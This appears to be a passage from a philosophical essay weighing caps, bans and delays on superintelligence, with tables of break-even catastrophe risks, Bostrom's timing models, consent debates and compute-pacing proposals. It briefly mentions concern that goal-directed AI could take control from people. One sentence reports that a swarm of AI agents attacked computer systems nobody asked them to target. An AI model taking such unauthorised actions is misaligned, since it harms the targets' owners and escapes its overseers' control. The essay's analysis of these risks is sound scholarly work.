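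If the strongest AI would have been safe, the cap is levelling down, even though the remaining AI is good. The first group is at 60 when it could have been at 100, nobody is better off, and the gap falls from 60 to 20. Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost". Some of the patients whom faster cures would have saved are probably in the second group, in which case the cap harms both groups.

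Supporters of the cap can answer that the example has left out their whole reason for wanting it.

### Adding a risk of catastrophe

Let p be the probability that the strongest AI causes a catastrophe that puts everyone at 0. Without the cap, the groups get (100, 40) with probability 1 − p and (0, 0) with probability p. With the cap, they get (60, 40) for certain. This overstates the cap's benefit by assuming that it removes the risk completely.

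In expectation, members of the second group each have 40(1 − p) points without the cap and 40 with it, so each gains 40p from the cap if p is above zero. Members of the first group each have 100(1 − p) without the cap and 60 with it, so they gain only if p is above 40%.

Judged in prospect, then, the cap is not levelling down, because somebody benefits. But that is a very easy test to pass. If the risk were one in a million, the second group would gain 0.00004 points each and the first group would lose almost 40, and the cap would still not count as levelling down. Whether the trade is a good one depends on how much weight each view gives to the two groups and to the catastrophe:

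| Way of judging | Without the cap | With the cap | Cap wins when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected sum of well-being | 140(1 − p) | 100 | 29% |
| Prioritarian, judging prospects | 16.3√(1 − p) | 14.1 | 26% |
| Moderate egalitarian, k = ½ | 110(1 − p) | 90 | 18% |
| Prioritarian, judging outcomes | 16.3(1 − p) | 14.1 | 14% |
| Chance of falling below 40 | p | 0 | 0% |

The prioritarian rows use the square-root formula. A prioritarian who judges outcomes scores each possible result and then averages the scores. The result (100, 40) scores 10 + 6.3 = 16.3 and the catastrophe scores 0, so the average is 16.3(1 − p). A prioritarian who judges prospects works out each person's expected well-being and then takes square roots. This method gives less weight to the catastrophe, because each person's good outcome in one future offsets their bad outcome in the other before the formula gives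 any priority to low levels of well-being.

The egalitarian row uses the sum minus half the gap. Counting the gap lowers the break-even risk from 29% to 18%. The prioritarian who judges outcomes doesn't count the gap but accepts the cap at an even lower risk.

The last row is a sufficientarian view that minimises the chance of falling short of "enough", here set at 40. Since only the catastrophe would put anyone below 40, this view favours the cap at any risk above zero, but that result depends on the threshold. If "enough" were 70, nobody would have enough under the cap, while the first group would have enough without it unless the catastrophe happened, so the same view would reject the cap at every p below 100%.

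The results are also sensitive to the assumption that stronger AI does nothing for the second group. If it would raise them from 40 to 50, they gain from the cap in expectation only if p is above 20%, and the break-even risk for maximising the sum rises from 29% to 33%. The case for a cap therefore depends as much on how widely the benefits of AI would spread as on how dangerous it is.

Judged by its outcome, the cap saved everyone if the catastrophe would otherwise have happened and levelled down if not, but nobody will observe which is true. A cap that levelled down need not have been a mistake, just as a household isn't wrong to buy fire insurance if it never has a fire, though it ends up poorer. Unlike ordinary insurance, the cap protects everybody while the first group bears nearly all of the loss.

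### The catastrophe as levelling down

A catastrophe that killed everyone would also level down, and far more than any cap would, because the gap would fall from 60 to 0 and nobody would gain.

Telic egalitarians must therefore find something good in the catastrophe as well. If k is one half, the formula gives a loss of 110 points instead of 140, because the end of inequality offsets the other 30. A moderate can say that this is a tiny consolation in a terrible event. Strong egalitarians have a bigger problem, because if k is above about 2.3, the unequal world of (100, 40) scores below zero, and it would be better for everyone to be at 0.

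An egalitarian could reply that universal death does not produce equality, because if everyone died on the same day, an eighty-year-old would have had eighty years of life and a baby less than one. This reply works for egalitarians who compare whole lives. But it makes their complaint about extinction depend on people being of different ages, which is surely not why extinction would be bad.

Most supporters want a ban for reasons other than equality. The organisers of the superintelligence statement list economic obsolescence, lost freedom, national security and extinction among their concerns. Scher and colleagues are mainly worried that AI systems with goals of their own would take control from people.

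A ban adopted for safety could become levelling down, depending on the conditions for lifting it. Suppose lifting it required both scientific agreement that superintelligence was safe and public support. If scientists agreed but the public withheld its support because only rich people would benefit at first, the ban would stay in force for the sake of equality. Scher and colleagues similarly suggest that leaders might want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power before lifting restrictions. Waiting might be wise if it produced a fairer arrangement, as when Benton County suspended all marriage licences for a time. If it produced nothing, the ban would have become levelling down.

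### Should prioritarians judge prospects or outcomes?

The gap between 14% and 26% in the table comes from a dispute among philosophers about prioritarianism under risk. Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, imagine a person who will develop either a very severe impairment or a slight one, with equal probability. One treatment would partly relieve the severe impairment, and another would completely cure the slight one. The person must receive one treatment before anyone knows which impairment will develop. Surveys suggest that people tend to be indifferent between the two treatments, which is some evidence that the benefits are equally large.

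If so, it seems reasonable to give this person either treatment. But prioritarians must favour treating the severe impairment, because the person would be worse off with it. Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that this treats one person's two possible futures as if they belonged to two people. They agree that the worse-off person has the stronger claim when there are two people, one with each impairment.

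The objection is most serious for a cap if everyone is in the first group. Without the cap, everyone gets 0 with probability p and 100 otherwise. With it, everyone gets 60. The cap therefore lowers everyone's expected outcome until p reaches 40%. A prioritarian who judges outcomes by their square roots supports the cap once p reaches about 23%. If p is 30%, this prioritarian would impose a cap that everyone had a self-interested reason to refuse.

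Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, replies that an act can be worse for people in prospect without being worse for them in fact. He imagines that one of two strangers, Tom and Ted, is at 10 and the other at 80, but we don't know which. We could raise whoever is at 10 to 20, or raise whoever is at 80 to 91. The second act gives each of them a slightly larger expected benefit, 5.5 rather than 5. Parfit thinks we should still help the person at 10, since we know that one of them is there and not knowing his name is irrelevant. He finds it hard to see why Tom's claim would be weaker if Ted did not exist, since Tom's own situation would be the same.

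This reply is less convincing about extinction, because either everyone does well or everyone dies, so nobody is certain to be badly off. Parfit has a separate example about shared fates, in which it is equally likely that everyone will suffer greatly or that everyone will be happy. We can either relieve some of the suffering or add slightly more to the happiness. He thinks we should relieve the suffering, even though there is no inequality to reduce in either future. Voorhoeve answered that we may care more about suffering than about happiness, whoever is worse off. Parfit replied with an example of a mountaineer who is in pain on a summit but is doing better overall than someone who is not in pain. If we don't favour relieving her pain, he argues, then our concern in the first example was for people who are badly off. But a sudden extinction might involve little suffering, so the shared-fate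 example supports a cap less directly than it first appears to.

Parfit also thinks we should be cautious when we choose for people whose wishes we do not know, but that if a patient is awake and prefers the riskier treatment, we should respect that choice. Governments can ask the public what it prefers, and the demand for "strong public buy-in" would serve partly the same purpose as a patient's consent. The large difference is that a majority would also be accepting the risk for people who refused it.

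Parfit also extends the prioritarian view to prospects. He says we have stronger reasons to benefit people the worse off they are "or expectably are". A prioritarian can then accept much of what Otsuka and Voorhoeve say about particular cases. Parfit only partly settles how much weight to give actual and expected well-being, but with the figures above, any mixture puts the break-even risk between 14% and 26%.

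In the original example with two groups, the objection to prioritarianism helps the case for a cap. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, contrast a case in which a single person faces both a risk and a chance of gain with one in which a person "faces only the risk of the burden". Members of the second group are in the latter position, since they would have 40 if all went well and 0 if it did not. A member of the first group can tell himself that the chance of 100 was worth the danger, but he can't say that to someone in the second group, who had no chance of gaining.

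### How large is the risk?

Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, according to Scher and colleagues, who consider even that unacceptable. They also cite Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10% to 25%, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who said 20% in 2023. In a survey that year of people at leading AI conferences, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed people at every task.

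In the table, a 10% risk is enough to justify the cap only for the sufficientarian. A 20% risk is also enough for the moderate egalitarian and for the prioritarian who judges outcomes, but not for the other two. So anyone except a sufficientarian who thinks 10% is enough must believe that the example leaves something out or overstates the losses from the cap.

Both are plausible. At a risk of 10%, someone maximising the sum would accept a cap that left the first group up to 14 points worse off, and a prioritarian judging outcomes would accept a loss of up to 30. If Aguirre is right that Tool AI gives us nearly everything we want, the real loss may be well below 40. The example also counts only people alive now. Suppose that for each pair of people, one from each group, future generations would enjoy 1,000 points with or without a cap, unless a catastrophe prevents their existence. The break-even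 risk for the sum then falls from 29% to about 3.5%. People disagree about whether it is a loss when someone never comes to exist, and much of the disagreement about a ban depends on that question.

Uncertainty about the estimates does not by itself favour either side. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 39% should use 20% in every row of the table. But uncertainty does change the value of finding out more. Aguirre argues that waiting and rushing are not symmetrical, because we can build a safe superintelligence later and almost everyone would still benefit, but we could not undo a catastrophe.

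Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until danger appears to stop development, because no one can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous system. Once a system exists that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, a limit on training comes too late, and governments would also have to monitor how people use AI. In August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously at that stage. Developers have since released much stronger models, so a treaty signed now would probably need more intrusive controls than the one they drafted.

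### A ban that never ends

If waiting is cheap, it is because the wait is temporary. Suppose the cap lasts for a fraction f of the period we care about, after which the danger is solved and the first group rises to 100. The break-even risk for the sum is then

p = 0.29 × f

A cap lasting a tenth of the period is worthwhile if the risk is above about 3%, and a permanent cap only if it is above 29%. This simple calculation ignores people who die during the delay but would have been saved by stronger AI, and for them the cap is permanent.

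Critics have good reason to suspect that a temporary ban would become permanent. The superintelligence statement does not specify who would decide when scientists had reached consensus, or how much public support counts as "strong". The MIRI draft has slightly more specific conditions, including years of success at solving problems of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), wide agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, and controls on misuse. But researchers could not build stronger systems to test those methods on, so doubters could always say that the evidence came from weaker ones.

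The draft's voting rules also favour keeping the ban. Amendments need the consent of every member of the executive council, which at first means the United States and China, so either could block any loosening. The council must hold a review conference every three years, but it does not have to adopt the other countries' recommendations.

Scher and colleagues accept that the halt could last for decades. They say a five-year pause might reduce the risk a great deal but might not be enough, and that a treaty designed for a long halt can still end early. They also doubt that AI could do the alignment research quickly by itself, because the first systems able to do it might be too weak to solve the hardest problems, and stronger ones might not be trustworthy. These are fair reasons to prepare for a long ban, but they do not show that it would end when it should. A fixed expiry date that governments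 had to vote to extend would rightly put the burden of justification on those who want the ban to continue. The danger is that a deadlocked vote would end the ban whether or not the problem was solved.

### Cheating

A country that secretly built superintelligence during a ban might gain an overwhelming advantage over those that complied. That would shift power to cheaters and leave a larger gap than before. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

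Their answer relies on chips, because very few companies can make the most advanced ones and a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide. They think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Inspectors would monitor declared sites, and whistleblowers could get asylum abroad. The rule on surprise inspections looks weak, because inspecting a suspected site needs the agreement of the whole council, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of themselves. The draft allows both to run their own intelligence operations, and detecting violations may depend mostly on those.

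A cap that only partly works can still be worth having. If the risk without a cap is 20%, a prioritarian who judges outcomes prefers the cap only if it cuts the risk to about 7% or less. The second group gains from any reduction.

### Who enforces the ban

Enforcing a ban or cap gives the enforcers power over everyone else. In the MIRI draft, American and Chinese officials would approve large training runs, receive all the inspection data and track AI researchers' employment. As a last resort, coalition countries could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities of those developing superintelligence, including in countries that never signed. Joe Carlsmith sets out the case for capability restraint in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, and counts concentrated power among its dangers.

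Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers but think the alternative is worse, since an aligned superintelligence built today might be controlled by one to ten people. Aguirre admits that his caps would closely resemble nationalising a country's computing power, but he prefers that to a merger between governments and the companies that own the strongest AI. His proposal is less intrusive than theirs because it relies on a handful of chip companies and on limits built into the chips. Moving compute from AI research to AI users might slow progress with even less policing.

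This comparison decides the matter for relational egalitarians, who object to domination more than to unequal shares. It also affects the calculation for everyone else. If the powers needed for enforcement left the second group at 35 instead of 40, its members would gain from the cap only if the chance of catastrophe were above 12.5%, rather than at any risk above zero.

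## Delaying superintelligence while people die of other causes

The figures for a ban did not account for people who would die before it ended. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases or ageing that a superintelligence might be able to cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works out how much risk of extinction people alive today should accept for a chance of such cures, and how long they should wait for that risk to fall.

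His answers favour speed, and he thinks giving priority to the worse off would favour moving even faster. If he is right, a long delay does the most harm to the people egalitarians and prioritarians most want to help.

### The risk a patient would accept

Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to a bypass operation for someone with severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but without it the disease will probably kill them within months.

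*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes a person-affecting perspective, which counts the interests of people who exist now but not those of people who might be born later. In the discussion that followed, Bostrom said he would not endorse this view all things considered, but that it could be one part of a more plausible view.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Launching kills everyone with probability x. It raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

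x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, m₁ is that chance after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If the quality is the same, the formula is just one minus the ratio of the two life expectancies.

Bostrom puts average remaining life at 40 years. He assumes that after a successful launch of superintelligence, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if the risk that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At a 97% risk, people could expect an average of 42 more years (3% of 1,400), compared with 40 without the launch.

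If people would live only 60 years after a launch, the limit falls to 33%. It rises to 67% if those years would be twice as good as life now.

Doubt about the 1,400 years has to be very strong to change the result much. If a sceptic thinks there is only one chance in ten that superintelligence would bring such long lives, and expects 60 years otherwise, the average is 194 years and the limit is still 79%.

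The result depends more on treating a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as valuable as one of 40. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, although accepting and declining have equal value in the simple model. If the sceptic values a life by the square root of its length, the limit falls from 79% to 41%.

### How long to wait

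Developers could also wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the risk falls by the same proportion each year, and the best moment to launch is when it has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where r is the rate of decline, about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year.

Suppose the risk from superintelligence is now 50%. During a year's wait, each person has a 2.5% chance of dying of something else and so losing a 50% chance of 1,400 years of life. This lowers life expectancy by about 17 years. But the risk also falls from 50% to 45%, which raises life expectancy by 70 years, so waiting is clearly better. The yearly improvement shrinks as the risk falls, and the gain from waiting another year equals the loss after 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19%.

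Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. With safety improving by 10% a year, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give these waits:

| Model | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Discounted, and life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
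| The same, with diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it greatly reduces the value of the extra centuries but barely reduces the weight of a death next year. It also lowers the highest acceptable risk when the choice is between now and never. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life expectancy are worth about 33 undiscounted years and 40 are worth about 18, so that limit falls from 97% to 44%. Diminishing value also lengthens the wait, since it makes people less willing to risk the years they already expect.

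Very fast safety progress shortens the wait because the work finishes early, and very slow progress often shortens it because waiting buys so little. If safety improves by 1% a year, the basic model launches immediately at a risk of 50% and waits 14.3 years at 80%. (The published table gives 14.3 years for a risk of 95% as well, but the formula gives 31.4.)

The model gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, and this simplification matters a great deal. It would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, while Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million, or 0.8% of the population. Average remaining life can still be about 40 years, because most people's chance of dying is low now and high later. But the harm from a short delay depends on the chance of dying now. With 0.8% in the formula, the best wait at a starting risk of 20% is about eleven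 years instead of eight months. The true figure is a little lower, because the people alive today will age during the wait, but the basic model clearly makes short delays look more harmful than they are.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models another danger of waiting. In its model, an AI laboratory that pauses to do safety research avoids the risk of building stronger systems during the pause, but existing systems still pose a risk. In the simplest case, a month's delay is worthwhile when it reduces the risk from later development by more than the risk existing systems pose during that month.

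In Bostrom's more elaborate models, the best plan is often to develop a system capable of AGI quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He expects safety research to move fastest just after developers have such a system, because researchers can then study it and use it in their work.

He also models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk of killing everyone. A system with a 20% risk would pass four times out of five, so one pass is weak evidence of safety. Repeated tests can distinguish very dangerous systems from the rest, and in his model, launch comes earlier after passes and later after failures.

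### Old people and young people

The best date is not the same for everyone. Take one person who expects to live 5 more years and another who expects to live 60. In a choice between now and never, the first should accept a risk of up to 99.6% and the second up to 95.7%. If they value years by their square root, the limits are 94% and 79%. (The square root is a strong assumption. The estimates from health economics that Bostrom uses imply a milder curve, on which the average person's limit would be 93%, compared with 83% for the square root.)

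The difference is larger when they can wait. Under Bostrom's formula, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the first person should launch immediately, as they should at any starting risk below 65%, while the second should wait almost 13 years, until the risk is 13%.

Suppose a government chooses a delay of ten years. The first person has a 14% chance of living to see the launch, and their expected life falls from 700 years to about 160. The second person's expected life rises from 700 years to about 990. This delay is not levelling down, because the second person gains. If we measure how well off people are by the years they have left, the delay isn't even equalising, since the person with less loses and the person with more gains.

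A delay that did not improve safety would make both people worse off, and the person with 5 years left would lose far more. That would be worse than levelling down, because the gap between them would also grow.

Bostrom applies the same reasoning to people who are sick or poor. People whose lives are hard now risk less by gambling on superintelligence, and people who are dying cannot wait for better odds. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in remaining years of life is considerably smaller because poor countries have younger populations, but poor people still have less time left on average.

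All of this assumes that the old and the poor would get the treatments. Bostrom leaves out most questions about who would benefit from superintelligence, including whether the leading country's citizens would gain more than others. A poor person with 40 years left, no chance of getting the treatments and nothing else to gain should accept no risk. That person is in the same position as the second group under a ban, whose members faced only the danger. If the treatments would give the person 1,400 years left instead of 40, a one in a hundred chance of getting them would raise the highest acceptable risk to 25%, and a one in twenty chance would raise it to 63%.

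How soon treatments arrive matters most to the old. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, because new medicines need long trials and take time to reach the whole world. He assumes that death rates would drop at once after a successful launch of superintelligence, though it might face some of the same obstacles. If the treatments took 20 years to arrive, the person with 5 years left should accept a risk of up to 84% and the person with 60 years left up to 94%. The old would then have less reason to hurry than the young, because most of them would die before the treatments came.

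### What counts as being badly off

Prioritarians need to decide how length of life affects who counts as worse off. Suppose the person with 5 years left is 80 and the person with 60 years left is 25:

| Measure | Aged 80 | Aged 25 | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years left | 5 | 60 | the 80-year-old |
| Years already lived | 80 | 25 | the 25-year-old |
| Total years | 85 | 85 | neither |
| A "full cup" of 70 years | full | 25 of 70 | the 25-year-old |

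Giving priority to people with the fewest years left favours old people and so an early launch. Giving priority to people who have lived the fewest years does the opposite, but Bostrom rejects that measure. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of a treatment that would let its recipient live to 50. It seems implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to the dose just because he has lived for less time.

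Counting total years fits that example better, since both patients would otherwise live 30 years. In rich countries this measure probably favours speed slightly, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress and can expect longer lives in total. Bostrom estimates that people now aged around 80 can expect the shortest total lives. He isn't sure whether the measure favours speed or delay in poor countries, where many infants die.

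On Bostrom's fourth measure, a human life is like a cup that is full at about seventy years. Dying before then is bad, but living much longer adds little. This is close to a sufficiency view with a threshold of seventy years, and it favours a much longer delay. Suppose the 25-year-old has an 80% chance of reaching 70 without superintelligence. A successful launch would raise that to about 97%, so launching improves the chance only if the risk of catastrophe is below about 17%. The 80-year-old is already past seventy, so on this view he has almost nothing at stake.

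The view does not always favour delay, though. A 30-year-old with terminal cancer has had less than half of a full life and has almost no chance of living the rest without a cure, so on this view that patient has one of the strongest claims to an early launch.

Bostrom thinks the full-cup view confuses age with the hardships that usually come with it, such as pain, loneliness and illness. If treatments restored youthful health, he sees no reason why further years should stop being valuable at seventy. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health, which suggests that they valued their time highly.

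That study is good evidence against the claim that later years are worth little to the people who live them, but much weaker evidence against the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, which Bostrom distinguishes from his own cup. Supporters of fair innings hold that people who die early miss their fair share of life, and so should have priority for treatment. They can agree that an 80-year-old loves life and still think that a 25-year-old has the stronger claim. But a fair share depends on how long people normally live, so it would presumably be much longer if people normally lived to 500. Supporters could reasonably object to gambling a young person's first seventy years to give others their second century, but this would be harder to object to once long lives were common.

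### Priority before and after the gamble

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favours speed, because people who are badly off have less to lose from the gamble and could gain more. This argument is based on people's prospects, but prioritarians can also judge outcomes, as in the case of a ban, and doing so here counts against speed.

The difference appears when we compare launching now with never launching for the same two people, who have 5 and 60 years left. The table measures well-being by years left, and its prioritarian rows again use the square-root formula. The second column replaces the 1,400 years with 100, for readers who find such long lives implausible.

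| Way of judging | Highest acceptable risk, if 1,400 years follow | Highest acceptable risk, if 100 years follow |
|---|---|---|
| Expected sum of years | 97.7% | 68% |
| Prioritarian, judging prospects | 98.2% | 75% |
| Prioritarian, judging outcomes | 87% | 50% |

If we judge the launch by people's prospects, it mostly helps the person with 5 years left, so giving priority to the worse off raises the acceptable risk. But if we judge by outcomes, the catastrophe is the worst possible distribution because it leaves both people at zero. The square-root formula gives the most weight to a person's first years, which the catastrophe takes from everyone, and little weight to extra centuries for people who already have centuries.

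So Bostrom's claim that a prioritarian view shortens the wait holds only for some prioritarians. Parfit's example of Tom and Ted, where we know that one of them is badly off but not which, gives a reason to look at outcomes. With superintelligence, everyone knows who has little time left, and that person wants the gamble. If we refuse because of how badly off she would be if it failed, we will find that hard to justify to her. Refusing is much easier to justify to the 25-year-old, who has far more to lose.

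### Who agrees to the operation

A patient who chooses a risky operation risks only their own life. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, instead compares AI development to a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing the passenger and two close relatives. The driver asks first, but Häggström argues that AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

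He does not think medical consent can carry over directly to superintelligence, because giving everyone a veto would block every large project, while denying some people a veto would expose them to a risk they had not agreed to. He asks instead for collective democratic consent, which would need a well-informed electorate and elections fought largely on AI risk.

In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population and objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". Bostrom answers a similar complaint in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, saying that a patient normally makes the final decision, but someone can still work out the trade-offs to inform it. He leaves open who should decide about AI.

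That is a fair defence of the calculation, but the surgery comparison leaves out the disagreement among patients. There are billions of them, they want different dates, and there can be only one operation. Half the world's people are younger than about 30, and most have decades left. If everybody voted for the date that suited them best, the result would probably be a long wait. A majority vote gives no extra weight to the minority who are dying, so deciding by consent can conflict with giving priority to the worse off.

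Häggström also doubts that people would accept anything like Bostrom's limits. He thinks the average person would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand-year life. This is a guess, since he cites no survey, but nobody has shown that most people would accept 20% either.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept for the benefits of AI, and put his own at 2%. Häggström points out that this limit cannot apply separately to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

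The best recent poll is only weak evidence about consent. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of American adults, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, thought AI was developing too quickly. A quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. The poll covered 2,140 people in late September and had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

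These answers give little support to the claim that the public wants more speed. But the question was about pace, and people can think AI is moving too fast because of jobs or energy use without having any view about extinction or longer lives. Bostrom's own plan includes slowing down at the end. A useful poll would describe the gamble, ask what risk people would accept, report the answers by age and health, and include people outside the United States.

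### The people the model leaves out

In a footnote, Bostrom says that x can also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. The simple model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people. One critic finds the certain deaths plainly monstrous, and adds that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the 97% chance of extinction is worse, because the certain deaths leave survivors who can have children. So people who reject the certain deaths should also reject the 97% chance of extinction.

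The argument is good but not conclusive. Killing 97% of people would leave a vast inequality between the survivors and the dead, whereas everybody shares the same fate in the first deal, so an egalitarian could prefer the first. People may also object to the second deal because somebody would have to carry out the killing, though choosing the victims by lottery would give everyone the same chance of surviving. Still, the comparison shows how much the average hides, since at 97% both deals raise life expectancy by two years even though almost everybody in them dies.

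Leaving out future people also has an odd consequence when applied to the past. Suppose someone in 1500 with 30 years left to live had been offered the same gamble for a life of 1,400 years. Under the rule, they should have accepted a 97% risk of human extinction. If they had lost, nobody alive today would have existed, and the calculation would not have included any loss to us.

Some people reject levelling down because they think an outcome can't be worse unless it is worse for somebody. This principle also seems to imply that it isn't bad if future generations never exist. They can restrict the principle to choices that leave the same people in existence, as they can in response to Temkin's case of the generation that uses up its resources, but they then need some other way to judge extinction.

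People alive today also care about what happens after they die. Bostrom considers only their concern for people who already exist. He argues that older people's concern for their grandchildren favours delay, that younger people's concern for their parents favours speed, and that the two roughly cancel out. Häggström objects that the calculation leaves out his concern for generations not yet born.

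*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) presents an economic model of how risk affects people's patience. In the model, purely selfish people respond to the risk of human extinction just as they do to the risk of their own death. People who care about their descendants respond differently to the two risks, because children can partly make up for one person's death but not for extinction.

A small change to the go/no-go rule gives a sense of the size of this effect. Suppose a person values humanity's survival as much as V extra years of their own life, and that humanity would certainly survive without superintelligence. With 40 years against 1,400, the limit becomes

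1,360 / (1,400 + V)

To bring the acceptable risk down to 10%, V has to be 12,200 years, or only 140 if people would live just 60 years after a launch. Someone who cares moderately about future people can therefore still accept a large risk if they expect to live for many centuries. If they expect 20 extra years, even modest concern for people not yet born rules out most of the risk they would otherwise accept.

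## Moving compute from AI research to AI users

Bostrom models delays that give people nothing extra while they wait. In 2026, researchers at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, proposed a slowdown in which companies would use less of their compute to build stronger models and more to run existing models for customers. This would benefit today's users but disadvantage people who would otherwise have had stronger AI sooner. That looks more like redistribution over time than levelling down.

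### The case for pacing

The plan is one version of "pacing", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. The idea spread through *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026 signed by 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies (Willison, 2026). They asked the US government to support international work on the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need.

According to the think tank IFP, the letter claims that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that automation would pose serious risks, and that the option to pace is a good response. IFP found some evidence for the first claim but thought the other two rested on qualitative arguments. It also called the term "pacing" vague. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes a post by one signatory, Dean Ball, who said he had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's.

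Anthropic's Dario Amodei took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), giving two reasons. The first is that progress had sped up since about the summer because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

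Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects a pause and outlines legislation that would include a speed limit. After finishing a frontier model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve later ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks.

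A waiting period gives users no extra service, so its benefit to them depends entirely on how much it reduces risk.

### The reallocation plan

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute, that independent auditors check the disclosures, and that companies then move compute away from capabilities research. They estimate that a 15% cap on this research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by roughly a year. Their example company changes as follows:

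| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research to make AI more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Software that checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The small remainder appears to be customer traffic that the company later trains on, which counts towards capabilities under the plan. Including it brings the capabilities totals to 66% and 20%, so the example is less strict than the 15% cap. About 70% of the compute moved out of research goes to customers.

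The company would log every job on its chips, express the compute from different chips in a common unit, and classify each job. Any work that improves capabilities counts as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. In the longer version on the plan's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest publishing the results every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities research.

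They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a company reporting 15% might really be using 21%.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a single AI company that can be used to roughly check the estimated delay. In its baseline, AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts in 18 months. Compute doubles every six months, and the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute spent on it. If research starts with 64% of compute, Gan's formula gives a delay of about nine months when that share is cut to 15%, seven and a half months at the example's 19%, and seven months at 21%. An estimate of a year is therefore a little high on these assumptions, but reasonable.

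### Better service now, worse service later

The companies lose under the plan, and so does anyone who would have benefited from stronger AI during the delay. Customers get more service at first, and everyone gains if the risk falls. How much customers gain depends on the baseline, because they would have received better models without the cap.

Gan's assumptions allow a rough comparison. Suppose that service is compute multiplied by model quality, that quality rises tenfold over the 18 months, and that customers would get 51% of compute once the research was finished, with or without pacing. The example company's customers would then fare like this:

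| Months from the start | Service with pacing, compared with none |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 times as much |
| 6 | 2.4 times |
| 12 | 1.9 times |
| 16 | 1.1 times |
| Just after 18 | 0.2 times |
| 24 | 0.5 times |
| 26 | the same |

Customers get more service than they otherwise would for about sixteen months, then less for the next nine. If we value service by its square root, as Gan does, its total value to them over the whole period is about a fifth lower, assuming nothing goes wrong. But if the company would have kept customers at 19% of its compute even after finishing its research, the total is about a tenth higher. So the effect on users depends heavily on what the company would have done with its chips after that research.

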